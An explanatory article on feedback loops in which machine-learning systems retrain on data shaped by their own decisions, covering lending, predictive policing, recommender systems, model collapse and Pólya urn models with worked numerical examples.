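# Avalanche effects in AI systems that learn from their own decisions

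## How a system comes to learn from its own decisions

Banks and other lenders use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan. These models use data on past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and lenders periodically retrain them on the loans granted since. The newer loans often improve the model, but a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. When the model wrongly rates some kind of applicant as a bad risk, the lender turns those people away and never learns that they would have repaid, so the next version of the model makes the same mistake or a worse one.

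An **avalanche effect** occurs when an error in a learning system's decisions affects the data the system learns from, making later errors of the same kind more frequent or larger.

An avalanche effect can start with a small chance error in the training data. In an invented example, a lender's first model is trained on 1,000 loans, ten of them to market traders. One in ten traders defaults overall, but three of these ten did. About 7 percent of random samples of ten traders would include at least three defaults. The model estimates the traders' risk at 30 percent, and the lender refuses anyone above 20 percent, so it stops lending to traders. A year later it retrains the model on 5,000 loans. The model now has five times as much evidence about everyone else, but its estimate for traders is still 30 percent because it is based on the same ten loans.

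### Training, labels and retraining

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the structure that most such systems share. The decision-maker knows certain characteristics of each person, called *features*, such as income or existing debts. The outcome that matters, such as repayment, is still unknown at the time of the decision. *Training* means fitting a mathematical function to past cases with known features and outcomes. The recorded outcome of a case is its *label*. The function then predicts the outcome for a new applicant, and a decision rule, in its simplest form a threshold, turns that prediction into a yes or a no.

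*Productive operation* is the period in which a system makes decisions that count, as opposed to development and testing. Many systems, which engineers call frozen, do not learn during this period. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "continuous learning" for training that continues while the system is in use. It distinguishes this from "self-learning", which means finding patterns without human supervision and may end before release. Continuous learning complicates product certification because two copies of the same system working in different surroundings can come to behave differently. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* reports a preliminary consensus in vehicle safety regulation against allowing continuous learning.

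A system can keep learning through *online learning*, which updates the model as new cases arrive, or *periodic retraining*, which waits until a batch of cases has built up. In periodic retraining, the developer may adjust the existing model or train a new one from scratch. Adjusting is quicker, but *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a guide for developers of AI systems, warns of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a model learned earlier. Both online learning and periodic retraining create a feedback loop if the new cases come from the system's own work, though the loop runs slowly for a lender that retrains once a year. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, point out that most deployed decision systems work in batches, and that the usual methods of batch learning are wrong for data that the system's own decisions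 have influenced.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a released large language model usually does not change while people talk to it. Instead, the company collects feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and then releases it. A feedback loop can still form, but it runs from one version to the next.

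### What other writers call it

"Avalanche effect" is not an established technical term in this sense. In cryptography it names a desirable property of a cipher, that a small change to the input, such as one flipped bit, should change about half of the output. Writers on machine learning usually add an adjective to "feedback loop" instead. Ensign and colleagues use *runaway*, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses *degenerate*, and Veprikov and Afanasyev (2024) use *hidden* in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*.

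The nearest published use of the avalanche image is "error avalanching", from Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*. They trained a language model on correct addition problems of up to six digits, then let it write all its further training examples with no outside check on the answers. They explain that in such a set-up, a small mistake enters the next round's training data, the model learns it, and performance usually collapses within a few rounds. They delayed this by having the model solve several equivalent versions of each problem and discarding answers that disagreed. The model reached over 98 percent accuracy on 29-digit sums before accumulated errors ended the training. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses "error avalanche" for the same pattern and finds that a model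 tolerates errors in its own training data up to a point, then its accuracy crashes. Both cases are close to model collapse, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) links to repeated training on a model's own synthetic output. Neither case involves decisions about people, but the same mechanism applies to systems that learn from such decisions.

### Three routes from a decision into the data

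**Selection** occurs when the decision determines which cases show an outcome, as happened to the market traders. This is called *one-sided feedback*. Employers see how well people work only if they hire them, and a court learns about reoffending only from the prisoners it releases. In policing, the feedback is only partly one-sided. Ensign and colleagues separate crimes that patrols discover, which enter the data only where the system sent a patrol, from crimes that residents report, which enter the data regardless of where patrols went.

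In **self-labelling**, the system's decision goes into the records as if it were the correct answer. Suppose the lender wants a label for every applicant and records each one it refuses as a bad risk. Forty traders apply during the year and the lender refuses them all. The records now list 43 of 50 traders as bad risks, and the lender's estimate of the share of traders who are bad risks rises from 30 percent to 86 percent, although about 36 of the forty would have repaid. The remedy would be an *independent label*, a correct answer obtained in a way that the system's decisions did not influence, but the lender has none for refused applicants.

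The German digital-industry association Bitkom (2019), writing about AI in insurance, concludes that cases a model has judged cannot be used to develop it further, because the model would increasingly confirm its own judgments and its existing errors would grow. A model starts becoming outdated as soon as it is finished, so the insurer needs fresh, representative data (data in which each kind of case appears about as often as in the population the system will decide on). But by using the model to judge new cases, the insurer makes them unsuitable for this purpose.

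**A decision can change the outcome.** *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the extra burden helps cause the default. The label is correct, so an auditor who checked the records against the facts would find no error. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) study the same problem in medicine, where clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model and so change the outcomes that the next model will learn from.

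When a prediction changes an outcome, the new outcome may contradict the prediction. Fybish and Susnjak also discuss models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If a high-risk prediction leads to extra care that keeps the patient well, the data then make such patients look safer than they would be without that care.

### Five feedback loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a finer classification. It treats the path from population to decision as a chain of components and classifies loops by which component the decision feeds back into. The resulting five loops cover all the examples in the 24 papers reviewed, and all five can occur in lending.

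| Loop | What the decision changes | How it can look in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Some people stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan alters someone's ability to repay |
| Feature | The characteristics on file | Repayment raises a credit score, default lowers it |
| ML model | The data for training or validation | Only granted loans show repayment |
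| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default likelier |

Selection corresponds to the ML model loop, and a changed outcome corresponds to the outcome loop. Self-labelling also fits the ML model loop, because a stored decision changes the training data. However, the examples Pagan and colleagues give for that loop (hiring, credit and policing) all involve selection. The individual loop affects later data by changing the person, and the feature loop does so by changing the person's file.

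The sampling loop also selects data, but through people's decisions about whether to use the system. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition. Voice assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers, some of whom may stop using them. The developer then receives recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next model may work even worse for everyone else. The developer may not notice, because the people who had trouble are no longer in the data.

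They also simulated the loops on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two nearly equal groups, one more interested in an item than the other. Users who were not recommended the item left, and the chance that a replacement came from a given group equaled that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. This result depends heavily on the replacement rule, so it is an illustration, not an estimate of what happens on real platforms.

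Errors shrank in other runs. In the simulation of the feature loop, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but new observations removed the error. In the simulation of the ML model loop, predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but took far longer for the other. They became accurate for that second group only because measurement noise occasionally pushed one of its members over the threshold, which let the platform observe how that user responded. A feedback loop can therefore correct an error if the data still contain the information needed to correct it.

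### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting an avalanche effect runs as follows:

1. The system's decisions determine which cases or labels enter its training data.
2. The system learns from those data as if they were a fair sample with correct labels.
3. An error therefore returns in the next data at full strength or more.
4. The first data meet little that could outweigh them.

Conclusion: early unrepresentative data persist, or their effect grows.

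Whether Premise 1 is true depends on the setting. It is false in weather forecasting, because a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain, and the weather station measures the rain whatever the forecast was. In the terms of Pagan and colleagues, a system that retrains on every case regardless of its decisions has memory but no ML model loop.

Premise 2 concerns the training method. Fybish and Susnjak note that standard supervised learning assumes a fixed distribution of data. A lender no longer fully satisfies Premise 2 if it records why each case is in its data and corrects for this in training.

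Premise 3 is the most demanding, and its "therefore" is too quick. Suppose the lender's model had instead rated the traders as safer than they are. The lender would have granted the loans, seen the defaults and corrected the estimate at the next retraining. So the same system can correct its lenient errors and keep its harsh ones. An error that is kept can also either stay at full strength or grow. With selection alone, the estimate for the traders stayed at 30 percent; it rose to 86 percent only with self-labelling. Only a growing error is literally an avalanche. Whether an error stays the same or grows depends on the amplification factor, which is the size of the error after one round of learning divided by its size before.

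Premise 4 is about when the bad luck occurs. If the lender had already made 1,000 loans to traders, with the normal 100 defaults, the ten unlucky loans would have raised its estimate of their default rate only from 10 percent to 10.2 percent, and it would have kept lending to them. Bad luck that does lasting damage in the first month would do almost none in the tenth year, unless the lender had discarded its old data or gave new cases much more weight.

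### Drift, poisoning and performative prediction

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the data or in the relation between features and outcomes. Its cause is often outside the system, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis, whereas an avalanche effect can begin without any outside change. The two overlap when the system itself causes the change, and Fybish and Susnjak class such changes as a subtype of concept drift.

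*Data poisoning* is an attack in which someone deliberately plants false or misleading cases in the training data. The damage from an avalanche effect may look similar, but it can arise from ordinary operation without an attacker.

*Performative prediction* is the broader idea that a model in use changes the data it later receives. Pagan and colleagues use it as an umbrella term for shifts that any of their five loops can cause. It covers self-defeating predictions, like the one that keeps a patient out of hospital, as well as predictions that make an error grow.

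## When an error grows with each update and when it fades

Whether an error returns in the next training data at full strength or more (premise 3) depends on what share of that data the system labeled itself and on how the decision rule changes an error the model learned from its data.

Call the share *s*, and suppose that the remaining data carry independent labels without error. Call the effect of the rule *a*. If the training data overstate a group's risk by 10 points and the system's decisions overstate it by 12, then *a* is 1.2. After one round, a share *s* of the new data contains *a* times the old error and the rest contains none. On average, therefore:

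next error = *s* × *a* × present error

The amplification factor is *s* × *a*. Suppose *a* is 1.2 and the error starts at 10 points. If the system supplies half of the new labels (*s* = 0.5), the factor is 0.6, and the error falls to 6 points, then 3.6, then 2.2. If the system supplies 90 percent, the factor is 1.08, and the error grows by 8 percent a round, doubling in about nine rounds. The error stays constant when the system supplies about 83 percent of the labels, because *s* × *a* then equals 1.

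These numbers are an illustration, and the formula leaves out a good deal, including *saturation*, the limit on how far a real error can grow. The lender that recorded all forty refused market traders as bad risks started with an estimate of their default rate that was 20 points too high. The rate in its new records was 90 points too high, because only a tenth of those traders would have defaulted. Combining these records with the ten old loans raised the error from 20 points to 76, a factor of 3.8. Another forty refusals would raise it only to 82 points, a factor of 1.08, and it can never pass 90. Most of the damage happens in the first round, so an auditor who arrives later sees a nearly stable system.

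The formula also assumes that each round's data replace the previous data. If the system instead adds new data to the old, the error still grows when *s* × *a* is above 1 and fades when it is below, but both happen much more slowly. For small batches, the error is proportional to the size of the whole data set raised to the power *s* × *a* − 1. The data set would have to become almost 6,000 times as large for the error to double in the growing example, and nearly six times as large for it to halve in the fading example.

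Finally, training can add a new error in every round, even if the decision rule passes on the old one unchanged.

### A limit on growing bias

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out what happens when each round adds such an error. They start with a model that tags photos. Some people tag their photos by hand before posting them online, others let the model do it, and the developer later collects all the photos to train the next version. Each round adds *m* new examples with human labels and *k* with the model's labels to the data already collected, so the share *s* is *k* / (*m* + *k*). The kinds of photos people take stay the same, and only the labels change.

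Taori and Hashimoto track a bias, meaning some measurable property of the labels, such as how often the model labels a person as female. They call a training method *uniformly faithful* if the average bias of its models stays within a distance δ of the bias in their training data, whatever the labels in those data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in the preprint of *Data Feedback Loops*, had called the same condition *consistent calibration*. If a method meets the condition, and δ does not increase as the data set grows, the model's bias never moves further from that of the human labels than

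(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ

however many rounds follow. With half of the new labels from the model, the limit is 2δ. With 80 percent, it is 5δ.

The limit follows from assuming that every model adds δ to the bias *d* of its training data. Once the process settles, the model-labelled share of the data has a bias of *d* + δ and the human-labelled share has none, so *d* = *s* × (*d* + δ). The model's bias is then δ / (1 − *s*), which equals the limit above. In effect, *a* is 1, and the factor *s* × *a* stays below 1 as long as people label some of the data. The condition therefore rules out unlimited growth from the start. It is still an open question whether real systems meet the condition, and how small δ is in those that do.

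Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three experiments. The first used a collection of 5 million artificial images, arranged so that half showed dogs. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 images and added 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds. The share of images that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both results were well within the limit. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points because the data set grew tenfold, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have had no reason to worry about the bias. In a harsher version, each new model trained on only 50,000 images drawn from the growing data set, so that δ could not shrink. The bias grew more and came closer to the limit.

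The second experiment used photos of people doing things such as cooking. In the activities that Taori and Hashimoto selected, the people in 70 percent of the human-labelled images were female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90 percent of the time. Here δ is 20 points, which makes the limit useless, because 70 percent plus twice δ is more than 100 percent. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" in 97 percent of cases when it supplied 80 percent of the new labels. Even when humans supplied half of the new labels, the figure rose to 95 percent. In activities with mostly male images, the predictions became more male.

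For the third, they used GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, to complete sentences, and added 4,000 of its completions and 1,000 human ones in each round. They compared two ways of generating text. *Nucleus sampling* draws each next word at random from the more likely candidates, in proportion to their probability. *Beam search* looks for the text that is most likely as a whole. As a simple measure of repetitive text, they counted quotation marks, which averaged 0.1 per human completion. Over 13 rounds, the model's average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical limit, which is lower in early rounds than its final value of 5δ. This does not contradict the theorem, because beam search is not guaranteed to meet the theorem's condition.

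The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5 percent with sampling and fell by about 3 points, to 11.5 percent, with beam search. Among the human completions the share was 23 percent, so a feedback loop can move a system further from its data in a direction people welcome.

### Why the likeliest answer is less stable

Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference with an example in which photos show female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, who look exactly alike. A model that always gives the likeliest answer labels every new photo "nurse". Adding as many of these model-labelled photos as there are old ones raises the share labelled "nurse" from 67 to 83 percent, which makes "nurse" an even likelier answer for the next model. If the model instead samples its answers according to their probabilities, it labels a random two thirds of the new photos "nurse", and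 the share stays at 67 percent.

In this example, sampling is more stable but less accurate. The sampled answer is right 56 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the likeliest answer. Few lenders would want to refuse good applicants at random to keep the proportions in their records correct. A threshold rule like the lender's behaves like the likeliest answer, refusing everyone with an estimated risk of 30 percent.

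The dog classifier was stable even though it always gave its most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to *distributional generalization*, a conjecture that classifiers which fit their training data almost perfectly also reproduce its proportions among cases they cannot tell apart. They used the idea to fix beam search by training GPT-2 five times as long, until it overfitted (learned its training examples too closely). The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the text became less coherent, and the model's rate of repeating memorized training text rose from 11 to 25 percent.

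### When the measured error shrinks

In these experiments, the researchers could measure the real bias because they knew the human labels, but an operator often has only records that the system has already influenced. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates what such an operator would see. An imaginary website estimates house prices, and some buyers and sellers settle on a price near the estimate. Each new sale replaces the oldest one in the data, and the website retrains its model at regular intervals. It tests the model on a quarter of the current sales, held out from training.

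When most users followed the estimates closely, the model's score on these test sales approached a perfect fit. The test prices had moved toward the model's estimates, so the score would have improved even if the estimates were far from what the houses would otherwise have sold for. When fewer than half of the users followed the estimates, the score could stay short of perfect or even decline. Khritankov conjectured, but did not prove, that such a loop exists whenever one round of use reduces the difference in measured performance between any two data sets by at least a fixed proportion.

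Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) describe the problem more generally in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*. They treat a whole round, from collecting the data to the users' response, as a mapping that turns one probability distribution into the next. For prediction problems, they apply this to the gap between the recorded value and the model's prediction. They prove that the gap shrinks to zero if the distribution stays under a curve that becomes ever narrower in a certain way, and that it spreads out without limit if the curve becomes ever wider and flatter. In the special case where each round only rescales the distribution and the rule never changes, the width changes by the same factor every time, as in the simple formula above.

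A developer cannot tell from the theorem which of these conditions a particular product meets. To explore that question, Veprikov and colleagues ran simulations with linear regression and two artificial data sets. The gap between predictions and records shrank toward zero when every user adopted the prediction exactly, but kept widening when every user adopted it with a lot of random scatter. When only one in ten used it, the gap hardly changed. They also argue that Khritankov's conjecture holds where the gap shrinks to zero. But a gap of zero means only that the predictions match the records, which by then consist of predictions. The simulations therefore show how a loop can conceal an error, but the size of the effect in any real housing market remains unknown.

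### Model collapse: replace or accumulate?

The same question applies to generative models, which produce text or images, when their output becomes training data for later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes model collapse in two stages. Rare kinds of content disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety.

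Chance alone can make errors grow with each update. If one text in 1,000 concerns some rare subject, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A model that learns only from such a sample cannot bring the subject back. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve. They fit the curve to a sample of fixed size, draw a new sample from the fitted curve, discard the old one and repeat. The variance eventually falls to zero, and the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. In the simple formula, *s* and *a* are both 1, so old errors never fade and every sample adds a new one.

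Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on real text, then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the one before it. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. Later models scored 20 to 28 points worse when the researchers kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when they kept a random 10 percent. The researchers generated the text by beam search, so part of the decline may come from the preference for likely text that made GPT-2 unstable.

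Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories rose from one model to the next when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to that data. The larger data set did not fully explain this, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when they replaced the old data with as much purely synthetic text as there was accumulated data. A model of molecule shapes also remained stable with accumulated data, but an image model's error kept rising slowly, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

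Linear regression illustrates the difference between replacing and accumulating data. When new data replace the old, each round adds an equal amount of error, so the total error grows linearly. When data accumulate, the synthetic data from round *i* make up only about 1/*i* of the total, and their contribution to the squared error is proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays below a fixed limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends this result from the average error to almost every individual run (that is, with probability one).

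"Avoiding collapse" here means that the error stays bounded, though it may still be larger than with real data alone. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), which defines collapse as a decline in performance, still warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce it. The theoretical work that followed Gerstgrasser and colleagues is mostly about whether the error has a limit or disappears.

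*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the most precise answer so far, for a bell curve in any number of dimensions. In its setup, real and synthetic data accumulate together, and no one knows which is which. For each round, Turgeman and Tirer multiply the share of the new batch that is real by the batch's share of all data so far. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite. Any constant share of real data is therefore enough, however small, and even a shrinking share can be enough if it shrinks very slowly. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also found that error stays bounded when data accumulate, while the guarantees of Barzilai and Shamir (2025) cover only a limited number of rounds if the sample size is fixed.

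However, the error can fall very slowly when most of each new batch is synthetic. If less than half is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, although from a higher level. With 90 percent synthetic data, the data set must become 32 times as large to halve the mean squared error, and with 99 percent, about 10¹⁵ times as large. At 90 percent, the error in Turgeman and Tirer's simulation even rose by a quarter before it began to fall. If no real data arrive after the first round, the mean squared error of the estimated mean never disappears, but it stays below twice its starting value. Turgeman and Tirer then repeated the test with an image generator. Every mixture with some real data improved on the first model, but with a large synthetic share, the improvement eventually stopped.

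Keeping the old data helps only if training still uses the relevant parts of it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines systems that first select which variables to use. If this step drops a variable that matters, the later model cannot recover it from the accumulated data.

An average can also hide what happens in a single system. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) follows errors in a memory that an AI agent writes for itself. In one setting, only 3.6 percent of 220 runs ended between the extremes of low and high error. The average error therefore describes almost none of the runs, which makes it a poor guide for an operator who has only one system.

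### Learning from games against oneself

A program that learns chess or Go by playing against itself trains entirely on its own games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random moves and became stronger than any human player this way. If *s* meant the share of training data that a system produces itself, *s* would be 1 here, and errors should persist or grow.

But *s* concerns labels, and the label here is the winner, which the rules of the game determine. If the program overrates a sacrifice, it plays the sacrifice, loses and lowers its estimate. The model that Zhang and Parkes trained on its own answers to addition problems had no such check, though a calculator would have provided one.

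The rules do not remove every error, because the program still chooses the positions it learns from. If it wrongly believes that an opening loses, it may stop playing it and never find out, like the lender with the market traders. It can also overrate an attack because its opponent, the same program, misses the right defence. Each win is recorded correctly, but it shows only that the attack works against that opponent. Once either side finds the defence, the attack starts to lose and the estimate falls.

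## Why the first observations can decide the long run

The ten unlucky loans to market traders did lasting damage because the lender had almost no other loans to traders to set against them. Premise 4 is about this lack of other data. We can calculate how much early luck matters using the Pólya urn, a model from probability theory.

### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same color, and repeats the process many times. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

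The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Likewise, after 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely, whereas 100 tosses of a fair coin give between 40 and 60 heads about 96 percent of the time. The share of red balls eventually settles at some value, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This is *path dependence*, meaning that the long-run result depends on the order or chance outcomes of early events.

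Suppose the first three draws are all red, so that the urn holds four red balls and one blue. The long-run share of red, *x*, now has the probability density 4*x*³. The chance of a lasting red majority is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 15/16, and the expected long-run share is 80 percent, the same as the present share. If the urn had started with 50 balls of each color, three reds in a row would have raised the expected share only to about 51.5 percent, and the chance of a lasting red majority to about 62 percent.

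On average, the urn preserves an imbalance without enlarging it, which corresponds to an amplification factor of exactly 1. Early draws matter more because they move the share further. The first draw moves it by 17 percentage points, but once the urn holds 100 balls, no draw can move it by more than one percentage point.

| Balls at the start, half of them red | Expected share of red after three reds in a row | Standard deviation of the long-run share, before any draw |
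|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 29 points |
| 20 | 56.5% | 11 points |
| 100 | 51.5% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 50.1% | 1.6 points |

Starting the urn with about four times as many balls halves the influence of luck. In a learning system, this influence depends on the number of cases of each kind. The lender started with 1,000 loans, but its decisions about traders were as exposed to luck as an urn with ten balls. The starting data must also be representative. An urn that starts with 80 red balls and 20 blue stays much closer to 80 percent red than one that starts with four red and one blue, which is a disadvantage if the correct share is 50 percent.

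No one can tell from the draws alone whether luck produced the result. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is fixed in advance at a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Tossing it repeatedly produces each sequence of heads and tails with exactly the same probability as the urn produces the matching sequence of reds and blues. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves more generally that, for records of success such as careers, every model in which success reflects talent has a path-dependent model that makes the same predictions, and vice versa. An operator therefore needs information from outside the system's own records to tell whether an option is better or just had a lucky start.

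### Stronger and weaker reinforcement

In the Pólya urn, the chance of adding a red ball equals the share of red balls. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general urn, in which this chance can be any function *f*(*x*) of the present share *x*. Several groups discovered this urn independently in the early 1980s. One of them, Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, extended the theory in *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (1987), which studies where the share can settle. If *f* is smooth, the share settles at a point where *f*(*x*) = *x*, but not at one from which small deviations tend to grow.

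Reinforcement is stronger than proportional when the leading option attracts a larger share of new choices than it already holds. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) describes a market with two products in which each new customer asks a few earlier customers what they bought, then buys the product most of them chose. If one product has 60 percent of the market and the newcomer asks three people, the chance that most of them bought it is 64.8 percent. The leader's share therefore tends to rise further until one product has the whole market, and early luck can decide which product that is.

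With weaker reinforcement, the start gradually loses its influence. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colors. Suppose it adds three of the color drawn and one of the other. When 80 percent of the balls are red, only 65 percent of the new ones will be red on average, so the share of red falls toward 50 percent. If the urn started with four red balls and one blue, the expected share of red falls to about 53 percent by the time the urn holds 500 balls.

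The amplification factor from the previous section is the slope of *f*, or how many percentage points the chance of adding red rises when the share of red rises by one point. It is 1 in the Pólya urn, 0.5 in this version of Friedman's urn, and 1.5 near an even split in the market example. But a factor below 1 does not guarantee a correct result. Friedman's urn, for example, approaches 50 percent because of its rule for adding balls, whatever the real proportions are.

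### How quickly old data lose weight

Every ball in the urn counts equally, however old it is. Observations in a *running average* also count equally, so after 100 observations each has a weight of 1/100. A system with a *constant learning rate* instead moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new observation. With a rate of 5 percent, the weight of the starting estimate falls to 60 percent after ten updates and to 0.6 percent after a hundred.

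Suppose the lender had kept lending to traders despite its first estimate of 30 percent, and ten of the next 100 had defaulted. A running average would put their risk at 11.8 percent, because the first ten loans would still have 9 percent of the weight. Updating the estimate at a constant rate of 5 percent would bring it to about 10.1 percent on average.

But a system that gives old data little weight is vulnerable to bad luck at any time. If each new loan has a constant weight of 5 percent, three defaults in a row raise an estimate of 10 percent to 23 percent, above the lender's limit of 20 percent. The same defaults would hardly change a running average based on 1,000 loans. Such a run is more likely than not to occur at least once in 1,000 loans.

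Reducing the weight of old data also fails when the system's decisions produce the new data. Suppose an urn process tracks only the share of red, which is also the chance that the next draw is red. Each red draw moves the share 5 percent of the way toward 100 percent, and each blue draw moves it 5 percent of the way toward zero. After 1,000 draws, one color usually has more than 90 percent, and eventually one color has practically everything. A color that starts with 80 percent takes over 80 percent of the time. Model collapse involves a similar loss of variety when new data replace the old.

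These calculations concern only the weights of the data. A neural network may also lose plasticity, its remaining ability to learn from new data.

### The urn as a model of police patrols

Ensign and colleagues used the urn to analyze *predictive policing*, in which software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. In their model, two neighborhoods share one officer. Each day the department draws a ball to decide where to send the officer, and adds a ball for that neighborhood if the officer discovers a crime there. Crimes in the other neighborhood go unrecorded that day.

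If the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either place, this is the Pólya urn with some days on which nothing changes. The long-run division of patrols depends on the starting records and early luck. It will almost never be an even split, although the crime rates are equal.

Unequal crime rates make the reinforcement stronger. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 60 percent of visits to neighborhood A and 50 percent of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, A would get 54.5 percent of the visits. But even if the department started with this division, A would produce 59 percent of the new records, because it gets more visits and each visit is more likely to find a crime. At any other division, A's share of new records would also exceed its share of visits, so its share of visits keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100 percent, however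 small the difference in crime rates.

This can take a very long time. In the example, A's total records must grow to about 64 times their starting number before the ratio of B's records to A's halves. If officers found crimes twice as often in A as in B, A's records would only have to grow to four times their starting number. When crime rates are similar, the starting records may therefore matter more over any realistic period than the eventual limit. If B starts with most of the records, it may keep most of the patrols for many years, even though A has more crime.

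Ensign and colleagues find that crimes reported by residents, which enter the records no matter where the officer is, reduce the distortion but do not remove it. In the example, if residents report as many crimes each day as a visiting officer would find, A's share settles at 57 percent instead of 54.5 percent. If they report a tenth as many, it settles at 73 percent.

### Correcting for where the officer went

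Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that filters the data going into the software without changing the software itself. The more likely the officer was to be sent to a neighborhood, the less likely the department should be to add a crime discovered there to the data. With two neighborhoods, the department can keep each discovery with a probability equal to the other neighborhood's share of the patrols.

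Suppose A gets 80 percent of the patrols. The department then keeps one in five of the crimes it finds in A and four in five of those it finds in B. On an average day, this adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 records for A and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.080 for B. A's share of the new records is 54.5 percent, which is correct. The visit probabilities cancel out, so any other division of patrols gives the same result. The amplification factor is now zero, and an early imbalance fades as correct records accumulate.

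The correction requires the department in this example to discard about 70 percent of the crimes its officer discovers. It works only if every neighborhood has a known, nonzero chance of a visit. If the software always sends the officer to the area with the highest predicted risk, the department has no discoveries from other areas to keep. The model also assumes that officers find crimes equally easily everywhere and that patrols do not prevent crime. If officers search people more aggressively in A, the corrected records will still overstate A's share.

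### Simulations with city data

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an independent estimate of drug use. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. They assumed that drug crimes occur where users live, as Lum states in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), her summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

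Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, to the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar. The simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so this result did not involve feedback. It shows how an algorithm can reproduce the bias in a large but unrepresentative set of starting data.

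In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted areas and other areas grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows that the loop can occur but not how strong it would be in actual policing.

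Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model and correction on the same Oakland data, using recorded arrests as the starting balls and the estimates of drug use as the real crime rates. Without the correction, patrols stayed concentrated where police had already made many arrests. The correction shifted patrols toward the estimated rates, both in the urn model and when the researchers filtered the data given to PredPol's algorithm.

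*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method that uses simpler statistics to find areas with high crime rates, over 300 simulated days of patrols in Baltimore. Both methods developed a racial bias through feedback. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, both systems tended to send more officers to white neighborhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and the crimes in its records.

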